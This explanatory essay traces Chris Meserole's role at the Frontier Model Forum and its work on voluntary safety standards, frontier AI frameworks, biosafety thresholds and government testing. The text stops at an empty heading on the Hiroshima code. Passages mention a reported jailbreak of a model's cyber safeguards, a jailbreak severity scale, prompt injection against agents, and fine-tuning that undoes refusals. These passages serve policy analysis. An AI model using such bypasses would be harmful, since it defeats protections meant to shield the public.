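# Chris Meserole on industry self-governance and government regulation of frontier AI

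## Who Meserole is and what the Frontier Model Forum can do

Chris Meserole has been the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum since October 2023. The Forum is a non-profit through which six leading AI developers work together on the safety and security of their most advanced systems. Before that, Meserole spent about eight years at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, where he wrote on terrorism, surveillance and artificial intelligence.

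His work bears on the unsettled question of how far companies can govern frontier AI among themselves and what that leaves to government. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and agents at a given time. Self-governance means the rules and practices that companies set for themselves, alone or together, without legal compulsion. It often takes the form of a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, listed seven companies that had just made such promises to the White House.

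Meserole presents company coordination and government oversight as complementary. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, he asked for closer communication between industry and officials so that new capabilities stop surprising policymakers (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He added that such partnerships are hard to run without testing expertise inside government. He avoids endorsing particular regulation.

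Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, described the same division of labour more bluntly when the Forum launched. He told Confino that companies bring detailed knowledge and research money, while the regulator can put a rule in place. Fagan expected regulators always to know less than the companies, and he thought policymakers, not the companies, should guard against undue influence. On that view, much depends on whether officials can trust what industry tells them.

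### How the Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and those six were its only members when Meserole described the organisation to the House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026).

The mission has narrowed since the early days. In the October 2023 announcement of his appointment, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the founders gave four aims: advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and help turn AI on society's biggest challenges. The last of these has gone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now sets out three mandates:

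- identify best practices and support the development of standards;
- advance the science of frontier AI safety and security;
- facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry.

The Forum applies these mainly to large risks to public safety and security, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and advanced cyberattacks. Discrimination, copyright and lost jobs fall outside that focus, so they remain problems for legislators and courts.

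The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* shows most clearly how the mandates work in practice. Under the first mandate, staff and member companies write briefs and technical reports. Many of these are about frontier AI frameworks, the published plans in which companies explain how they will find, measure and limit severe risks. One brief, from May 2025, describes an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Under the third mandate, the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange warnings about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

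The Forum does its scientific work largely through the AI Safety Fund, which has $12 million from the four founders and several philanthropic donors. The fund has made two rounds of grants, $4 million to 12 recipients and then, in November 2025, more than $5.2 million to another 11. One grantee, SecureBio, built a test of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help somebody troubleshoot practical work with viruses. The test is available to regulators and academics as well as to the companies' own safety teams, which makes it about as good an example as the Forum has of industry money producing something a government can use. The fund has become less independent, though. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, but the Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

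Apart from the fund, the Forum is small. It reports operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, and its members' fees pay for it. An operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees Meserole. Four of the six representatives, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. Microsoft sends its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon sends a director from its cloud business. The founders also promised, at the launch and again in October 2023, an advisory board with a range of outside perspectives, but the Forum's current account of its governance mentions only the executive director and the operating board.

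Getting in takes some doing. For purposes of membership, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model in wide deployment for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. The bar therefore moves up with the field but trails it by a year, and the Forum says it drew the line generously on purpose, to bring in more companies that could contribute. The conditions in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, as they stood in 2024, go well beyond technical ability. An applicant must:

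- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- show that its safety reviews cover a model's whole lifecycle and may delay or suspend deployment;
- support outside research, including third-party evaluations;
- commit to at least three years of funding.

A company that would never hold back a launch could not honestly meet these demands. But they are conditions of entry, and the Forum has published no penalty for a member that later stops meeting them, nor any procedure for deciding whether one has. It cannot fine a company, withdraw a model from the market or order an inspection, and it has no power over developers that never join. If the board wanted to discipline a member, the people voting would be employees of that company and the other five members, all of which fund the Forum through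 fees.

The Forum can document good practice, fund research and pass warnings between companies, but any measure that requires compulsion has to come from elsewhere.

### The policy against lobbying

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues, chambers of commerce and trade associations. These organisations may lobby, and many exist mainly to do so. The US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest lobbying spenders, has the same status. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, which is a small example of self-governance because the Forum adopted the policy itself and could drop it.

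When the Frontier Model Forum was new, Confino described it as possibly the first true AI lobby, and Fagan told him that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying.

In June 2026, Meserole explained to Congress why he stays out of policy advocacy. He wrote that he had joined the Forum because he believed more powerful models would require trusted and credible channels for passing information from industry to the public and to policymakers. To protect those channels, he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and try to inform the debate instead. This reasoning is sensible enough, since officials who suspect they are being lobbied will discount the facts they are given. But the distinction between informing and advocating is not always easy to maintain. In the same testimony, he urged policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing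 channels rather than create new ones, which most people would consider a view about policy even though it names no bill.

Meserole's silence on a bill is therefore neither support nor opposition. For example, two days before the June hearing, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to frontier models. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked the witnesses whether such vetting should be mandatory. In Hendrix's transcript, Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, replies that he was glad to see a voluntary approach, and Meserole gives no answer. This does not show industry resistance to mandatory testing, because Magaziner had asked the whole panel and spent the rest of his time on Cable. When he later asked which agency should do the vetting, whether voluntary or mandatory, Meserole talked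 about the expertise the job would require.

The member companies have no such policy of silence. Google's witness at the same hearing, Sandra Joyce, praised the executive order and said that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. Neither Meserole nor the Forum took that position. It would also be a mistake to credit them with the remarks by company executives that the Forum prints alongside his biography in *Meet Chris Meserole*. Anna Makanju of OpenAI says there that realising the benefits of advanced AI "requires oversight and governance", but does not say whose oversight.

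### Before the Forum

Meserole studied at Harvard, took two divinity degrees at Yale and completed a doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2017, according to his Brookings CV (Meserole, 2021). By then he was already at Brookings, where he became deputy director and later director of its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, which began in 2018 and works on the responsible governance of AI. He also organised unofficial talks between American and Chinese participants on AI and national security, with testing and evaluation among the main subjects.

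Much of his writing in those years was about social media, and he usually addressed his advice to the companies. In *How misinformation spreads on social media*, on the Brookings site, Meserole (2018) looked at two tweets that a Canadian journalist sent after an attack in Toronto, one describing the attacker falsely and the other accurately. The false one spread much further. He suggested that Twitter promote police accounts during an attack, warn users about early eyewitness reports, and either hire editors to remove blatant falsehoods from trending searches or let users flag them. He also asked users, especially journalists, to know their own biases, but he did not ask for a law.

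Meserole had criticized vague promises, though. In August 2019, after a white nationalist murdered 22 people at a shop in El Paso, he and the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman wrote an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Majalla reprinted as *How Big Tech Can Fight White Supremacist Terrorism*. The essay discussed the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments that governments and technology companies had made that May to remove terrorist content from the internet. The two called it an admirable start but "long on good intentions and short on specifics". They also wrote that nobody could properly judge Facebook's claims about its own performance without comprehensive data, and they wanted large platforms to publish response times and false-positive rates. Anyone assessing voluntary commitments in AI could use the same standard.

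In the essay, Byman and Meserole also objected to the Trump administration's reported plan to give the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting and telecoms regulator, new authority over social media companies. The commission would have used this authority to police supposed bias against conservatives, which they thought would make it harder for platforms to act against extremists. Their objection to this particular power and its purpose does not show that they opposed regulating the industry in general.

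A month earlier, Meserole and Byman (2019) had made a case for bringing several sectors together in *Terrorist Definitions and Designations Lists*. A company that wants to keep terrorists off its platform needs a list of them that is unbiased, global and close to real time. Academic lists, they argued, are unbiased and global but slow. Civil society groups can work in real time, but their lists tend to be local and to reflect the mission of whoever compiles them. Governments have global reach and classified information, but their lists are biased, and authoritarian states put peaceful dissidents on them. Since no sector could meet all three requirements and a good list might cost several million dollars a year, they recommended that companies, academics, civil society and governments build a shared database. They told companies to use government lists "with caution", but noted that companies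 are legally bound by some of them. Of Meserole's early writings, this comes closest to his later argument about frontier AI that each party knows something the others do not.

Meserole has publicly argued for specific, coercive measures when the target was a repressive state. In *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, Polyakova and Meserole (2019) recommended tighter export controls on surveillance technology and heavy sanctions on firms, including American and European ones, that supply regimes engaged in mass surveillance. They also proposed that democratic governments, technology companies and civil society write a code of conduct for digital governance together. Meserole's present restraint comes with his job, and it would be a stretch to read it as a long-held preference for leaving companies alone.

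He also had practical experience of industry-led cooperation. From 2020 he co-led a working group at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Google, Facebook and other large companies had created in 2017 to share information about terrorist activity across platforms. His group set out to map the algorithms that companies use to recommend and spread content, and to find possible points of intervention. VOX-Pol's *Content-Sharing Algorithms, Processes, and Positive Interventions Working Group* describes the work as a joint effort by industry, government and civil society that began by acknowledging how little was understood about what these algorithms were. He then worked on a follow-up report about methods for evaluating them.

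Saltman (2022), in *Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs*, counted 178 participants from 35 countries in that body's 2021–22 working groups, of whom 57 per cent came from civil society, 26 per cent from government and 17 per cent from technology companies. Meserole moved from this industry-founded organisation, where outsiders did much of the visible work, to the Frontier Model Forum, where company representatives hold every seat on the board. The comparison is inexact because working groups only advise, while a board governs, and the Frontier Model Forum does consult outside experts, for instance in its biosafety meetings.

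His first public statement in the new post, in the October 2023 announcement, was two sentences long and did not mention laws or the companies' promises. He said that powerful models held enormous promise, but that realising it would require a better understanding of "how to safely develop and evaluate them". A press release is limited evidence, but the emphasis had noticeably changed since 2019. He and Byman had argued then that the big platforms already knew how to suppress extremist content, because they had done it to jihadists, and that they held back with white nationalists for fear of a conservative backlash. The remedy was pressure and disclosure. With frontier AI, he started from the view that developers themselves did not yet know how to test their models well enough. If that was right, there were few reliable safety tests for a law to require in 2023, and somebody had to develop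 them first.

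## Standards and testing with the US and UK AI safety institutes

On 8 February 2024, three and a half months after Meserole's appointment, the Frontier Model Forum became a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brought together companies, civil society groups and other experts to develop new ways of measuring whether AI systems are safe. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement, ran the project. Explaining why it joined, the Forum wrote that safe AI depended on work by many kinds of organisation, and that it expected to both engage and learn from the other members.

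The consortium supported the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST that tests frontier models and develops guidance. In 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both before and after the change, the Forum proposed much the same division of labour, in which companies share what they have learned from building and testing models, while public bodies do the measuring, bring people together and turn good practice into standards. The Forum set out the details in five formal comments to government between September 2024 and March 2026. It neither asked for a binding rule nor objected to one in any of them.

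### What the Forum asked government to do

The first comment, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024), addressed draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The Forum wanted NIST to explicitly endorse marginal risk as the measure of danger, meaning the harm a model adds to what somebody could already do with a search engine or other tools. It also wanted NIST to explain which outside experts count as relevant, since a virologist with laboratory experience can judge a biological threat better than most AI researchers. And it asked NIST to distinguish clearly between a model and the system built around it, because a finished product often has safeguards that the bare model lacks.

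Marginal risk matters most here. It is a reasonable measure for weapons, but the Forum accepted that it suits problems such as bias less well, because there the concern is whether the bias exists at all. In its draft, NIST told developers to compare a model with the alternatives an attacker has, including other AI models. As those alternatives improve, the baseline rises and each new release adds less marginal risk, so the industry could become steadily more dangerous even if every model passed.

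The Forum also asked NIST to warn developers against publishing too much about their tests. Published questions can leak into training data and spoil the test, and operational details can help people get around safeguards. The Forum suggested releasing some prompts and withholding others, but did not suggest showing the withheld prompts to the institute in confidence, which would have let someone outside the company check them.

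GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, wanted the same draft to give firmer guidance. It asked NIST to specify which models the guidance covered and when following it was particularly important. It also wanted developers of the most capable models to adopt safety frameworks of the kind companies had pledged at Seoul. NIST issued a second draft in January 2025, with more guidance for other companies in the AI supply chain, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

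Much of what the Frontier Model Forum wants from government is research. Meserole signed its *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), on the dangers of combining a general-purpose model with a specialised chemical or biological one, such as a protein design tool. Hardly anyone had modelled those threats, so the Forum asked for rigorous threat models, then tests based on them, and studies of where a language model would really help somebody through a bottleneck. It added that the national AI safety institutes were well placed to set norms for reporting the results without spreading dangerous details.

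The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) answered the same request but asked the institute to do more of the work. The center wanted the institute to develop a standard suite of tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for verifying that safeguards work, and tools for detecting highly sensitive biological data in training sets. The two sets of requests are compatible, but a suite belonging to the institute would give government its own test, which companies could pass or fail.

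The Frontier Model Forum came closest to asking for official testing in March 2025, when the White House wanted ideas for an AI Action Plan. In its *FMF Response* (2025), the Forum pointed out that the government has expertise and intelligence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that no one else has. It therefore supported programmes in which government experts evaluate models before and after release, provided the programmes were voluntary, and asked for test facilities at bodies such as Sandia National Laboratories. This is the strongest part of its case for dividing the work between government and industry, because a company cannot easily judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous if the relevant knowledge is secret.

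By September 2025, NIST was drafting a general standard for testing AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) compared a frontier model with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The program takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so specifying what to test is fairly easy, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum wanted a separate appendix for such models that drew on its own technical reports, and wanted the result sent to the international standards committee for AI.

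NIST had already planned to give its finished draft to a private standards organisation as a proposal for a voluntary standard. A practice could therefore start inside a company, pass through a Forum report and a NIST draft, and become an international standard that nobody has to follow. This process spreads the companies' knowledge efficiently, but if their current practices are too weak, it also makes those practices official.

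The requests hardly changed when the institute became CAISI. The September 2025 comment repeated the points about marginal risk, outside experts, and models versus systems. In *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum thanked CAISI for developing voluntary guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It asked for guidance on which tools agents should have access to, and for rigorous ways to evaluate them. It also wanted research on prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads manipulates its behavior.

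The Forum's requests stayed much the same, but its vocabulary changed, apparently to suit its readers. In 2024 it described itself to the institute as dedicated to the "safe" development of frontier AI. By March 2025, two months after the change of administration and before the institute was renamed, it had replaced "safe" with "secure" and moved national security to the front. It used "safe" again in September and dropped it again the following March.

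There is little record of the Frontier Model Forum working with the UK AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. All five comments went to American bodies, and the Forum's *Publications* lists neither a submission to the UK institute nor a joint project with it. The Forum advised the US government in March 2025 to strengthen coordination with the institute, though, and Meserole cited the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in his testimony to Congress. One reason for the limited record, those tests suggest, is that the institute can assess a company's model without going through the Forum.

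### Meserole's testimony on standards and tests

In June 2026, Meserole told the House subcommittee that new capabilities do not in themselves require new security practices. He said developers should begin with what already works in cybersecurity, such as penetration testing, access controls and continuous monitoring, and adapt it where necessary. Agents need more adaptation than most software because the model and the software immediately around it can fail in ways that are hard to predict, a problem traditional security never had to deal with. Ordinary controls on an agent's tools and operating environment can still limit the damage. For riskier uses, he suggested that no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He acknowledged that such limits make an agent less useful.

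Meserole wanted work to continue on two existing standards projects. One is NIST's guidance on the security of agents, and the other is INCITS 594, an American standards committee's project to standardise frontier AI frameworks. A common standard would make the companies' frameworks easier to compare and give outside auditors something definite to check. It would be voluntary, but a legislature could later require it by law or a government department could write it into a contract, though he proposed neither.

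He also asked for investment in harder tests. Many public cybersecurity benchmarks are close to useless for comparing the best models, because those models now score so highly. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used benchmark. He argued that new tests should reflect what real attackers do and that no single method is enough, so he wanted automated benchmarks, expert-led exercises, and studies of how much a model helps a human operator. He credited CAISI, among others, with important investments in this work.

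Near the top of a benchmark's scale, small differences in score can reflect large differences in capability, which is a good argument for the harder tests Meserole wanted. His own use of a benchmark is an example. To show that recent progress was on trend, he cited a forecast from early 2025 that the leading score on a software engineering test would reach 87 per cent a year later. Mythos scored 93 per cent, which he called only slightly above the projection. The difference is small in percentage points, but the model failed 7 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the 13 per cent implied by the forecast.

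### A shared scale for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Some are trivial and others are dangerous, and in the summer of 2026 the lack of an agreed way to tell them apart became a serious problem. Researchers at Amazon allegedly found a way round the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5, a model made by a fellow Forum member, Anthropic. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the government saw a national security risk and immediately imposed export controls. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department used them on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

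After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, made with feedback from industry partners and the government. The scale was meant to let developers and governments discuss the risks in consistent terms. It has four scores, which add up to a level from zero to four, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The scale measures marginal risk, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools rates zero. Anthropic used the Log4Shell software flaw as an example. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe, but one that found it today would rate zero because every scanner detects it.

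The Forum then produced an industry version, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened to CVSS, the system that security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out four scoring categories:

- capability gain;
- capability scope;
- ease of deployment;
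- ease of discovery.

The first two concern what a jailbreak unlocks, and the others concern how easily someone could use it. A combined rating is meant to help companies fix the worst problems first and help policymakers understand reports of new ones.

The Forum calls this Version 1.0 preliminary and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. It also plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether higher ratings correspond to greater risk. Both are the right things to check, because a scale that fails on either would only make disagreements look more precise. The Forum will decide on changes in consultation with its members. Executives from five of them, all except Meta, praised the framework in the announcement, but none promised a particular response to a high rating, so each company still decides what to do about a serious jailbreak.

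### Who can make a company comply

One objection to this work is that it is not binding. The Forum has no enforcement power, and a company that has agreed to voluntary testing can later refuse it. Meserole pointed out in his testimony that many developers already had voluntary channels with the US government, including CAISI. He cited a May 2026 *Guardian* report on agreements that let officials review models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for national security risks before release. xAI was not a member of the Forum, so voluntary government agreements can reach companies that the Forum does not.

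President Trump's executive order of 2 June followed this approach. It called for early access beginning up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market anyway. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis described the result as a licensing system in practice.

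These events partly support the objection. When officials decided that a model was too dangerous to leave in use, they relied on legal power, and no Forum document could have removed it from use. But they used export controls, which are not a settled procedure for judging AI models, and nobody had an agreed scale for the problem that worried them. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of the voluntary system either. A government can compel a company without having a good test, and Meserole wants industry to help develop good tests.

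On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Forum; the other two are Nvidia and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditor deadline. Auditors give outsiders a better chance of discovering a broken commitment, but the accord is still voluntary.

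Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have been planning a stronger body to set standards. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards organisation modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, as an alternative to a new federal agency. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, traces the plan to that proposal. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the body with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

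The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李's detailed Chinese account of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and turn the companies' earlier promises into specific practices. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. CAISI already does some of that testing, but some planners doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up.

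Defenders of self-regulation can make a good case from these facts. The companies know their models best, and they can revise a test as soon as it stops being informative, while a law that named a benchmark could be out of date within a year. Government was also slow to offer an alternative. The three companies first wanted federal involvement, but a draft White House order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, assessed another voluntary agreement between the White House and AI companies. Londono considered the agreement's path towards self-regulation a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

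The critics' best argument is that companies have the strongest reason to weaken or ignore a safety standard when it would delay a valuable product, which is also when the standard matters most. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. 李 described worries that the authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in its standards. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and remarked that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions in response to public concern.

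*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief executive of one of the three companies, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, favours a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release. Meserole has not adopted this position, but Amodei's support for it weakens the idea that the industry as a whole regards voluntary standards as sufficient.

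FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires most American brokerages to join it, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The planners of the AI authority have not specified its enforcement powers, and they intend to start without government supervision. Unless Congress requires AI developers to join the authority, a developer that dislikes its standards can stay out.

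## The Seoul commitments and the G7 Hiroshima process

On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Six of them were members of the Forum, which had announced the day before that Amazon and Meta were joining. The other ten were Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The signatories included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, while every member of the Forum was American.

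### What the companies promised

The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out three outcomes:

- companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models;
- they are accountable for doing so, and assign people and resources to the work;
- they are appropriately open about it with outsiders, including governments.

The commitments are most detailed on risk management. Each company agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced it, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come to them. It must describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds,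 the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each had to publish a safety framework covering these points by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The commitments let each company set its own thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed one, though home governments may have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate". A company can later change its approach if it publicly explains why. It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but it should still share more with trusted parties such as its home government. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments.

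Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the agreement, particularly its promise to halt dangerous models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. There was already some reason for caution, though. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four major developers had agreed at the previous summit to let the UK institute test models before release, but three of them had reportedly not done so by late April 2024. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

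### How the Forum turned the pledge into guidance

In an August 2024 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that all its members had signed the Seoul commitments, and said it would work out what their frameworks should have in common. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the first result of that work, came out in November. It divides a framework into five parts: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, reducing the risks, and governing the process. It also matches each part to one or more of the commitments. This gave companies a usable outline, which most of them needed because only a handful had published a framework by then.

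The outline was softer than the pledge in places. At Seoul, companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. The Forum wrote of "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment", which could allow a company to keep using a finished model internally. It also made some governance measures optional, saying that frameworks "may list" commitments to ensure internal compliance. The brief did not replace the pledge, but a company that followed it closely could end up promising slightly less.

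The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, compared several ways of setting a threshold. A company can use the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It can set an explicit limit on the probability and size of a harm, as aviation regulators do, but AI has no comparable accident history for calculating such a limit. Most companies had chosen capability thresholds, which specify something dangerous that a model might be able to do. Meta started from outcomes, asking whether a model could uniquely enable a particular disaster. The Forum considered capability thresholds an effective compromise, and that seems right for now, since capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more informative than computing power.

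This advice came out on 7 February, days before the Paris summit, so it was probably too late to help anyone meet the deadline. The Forum held a side event at the summit on harmonising frameworks, and in April it began a series of technical reports on putting them into practice. By August the reports had covered capability assessments, risks and thresholds, safeguards, and third-party assessments. The Forum's guidance largely described what its members were already doing.

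Meserole spoke about voluntary safety standards at a BBB National Programs event in September 2024, and that November he was on a Paris Peace Forum panel assessing companies' voluntary commitments. His remarks at either event do not appear to be public. His clearest statement on frameworks is from December 2025. *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* called them "a new risk management instrument" for the most severe risks from the most advanced models, and said the Frontier Model Forum had played "a key role in pioneering" them.

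That gives the Forum a little too much credit. Its own *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) traces the idea to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks and METR, an independent research organisation, published an introduction to the concept. The Forum contributed by comparing the frameworks and giving companies a common vocabulary for writing them.

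### From a threshold to a safeguard

Biological weapons are the best example of how a framework is supposed to work, because the Frontier Model Forum's members agree most closely about them. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* found that, although their wording in mid-2025 differed in important ways, all six used some version of the same test: whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat.

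| Company | Whom the model would help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources from 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Somebody with few resources | No baseline in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
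| Microsoft | Somebody with a science or engineering education, at its "high" level | Currently available tools and information |
| OpenAI | A novice with basic technical training | Tools available in 2021 |

To determine whether a new model crosses Anthropic's threshold, a developer has to estimate how much further an attacker would get with the model than with the internet of 2023. Anthropic assumed that the attacker has funding, up to a year to spend and no specialist expertise.

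No single test can settle this, so the Forum recommends combining several. A benchmark such as SecureBio's virology test shows whether the model has relevant practical knowledge. Biosafety experts can then probe the model to see whether it produces or assesses dangerous ideas. In an uplift study, the developer measures how much better people without specialist training do a task with the model. The Forum suggests concentrating on the points where would-be attackers usually get stuck, including acquiring materials and troubleshooting laboratory work. Even with good answers from the model, an attacker still needs a laboratory and ingredients to make a weapon, so crossing the threshold should lead mainly to further assessment and stronger safeguards.

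If the model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards and asks a different question: is the remaining risk acceptable? In a June 2025 report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum described several that a developer can combine:

- removing dangerous material from the training data;
- training the model to refuse harmful requests;
- running separate software that detects and blocks dangerous exchanges;
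- giving the most sensitive capabilities only to verified users.

Each safeguard has weaknesses. Filtering biology out of the training data also removes knowledge that medical researchers need, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's refusals. The developer therefore tests the safeguards separately and together, often by paying people to break them. If the remaining risk is still too high, the developer should withhold the model.

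This process is sensible, and considerably better than deciding what to do after a model has turned out to be dangerous. But it depends on how developers interpret "significantly", which nobody has defined. The Forum acknowledged that developers have to use their own judgement, which makes their results hard to compare. Two companies could run the same tests honestly and come to opposite conclusions. The different baselines make comparison even harder, because a threshold like Amazon's becomes harder to cross as public tools improve, while OpenAI's stays fixed to the tools of 2021.

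Some frameworks also depended on what competitors did. In mid-2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another company released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google said its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic could also reconsider its requirements, but it promised to stay more cautious than the competing developer and to advocate for regulation.

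The companies have an understandable reason for these clauses. If only one developer holds back, the public may get little protection, because a reckless competitor can release an equally dangerous model. But this is also one of the best reasons for a law, since a rule that binds every developer removes the excuse that somebody else has lower standards.

### Who kept the promise

Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the number of signatories to 20 (MLex, 2025). In April, two months after the deadline, the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 published frameworks and saw in them "a growing industry consensus". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the same 12 companies in December.

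All six Forum members were on both lists, along with Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were on neither, although they had signed at Seoul and had almost nine months to prepare. MiniMax and 01.AI were also missing, but they had signed only days before the deadline. On these counts, 60 per cent of the signatories had published a document, which was the easiest thing to check. Although this is a fairly good result for a promise with no penalty, it is a poor one for a safety measure meant to cover the whole frontier.

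A published framework may still be poor. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed a way for governments, academics and civil society to grade them. Outsiders can use a rubric to judge whether a company's thresholds are clear and its plans credible. Checking whether the company follows those plans is much harder for them, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

### The Hiroshima code

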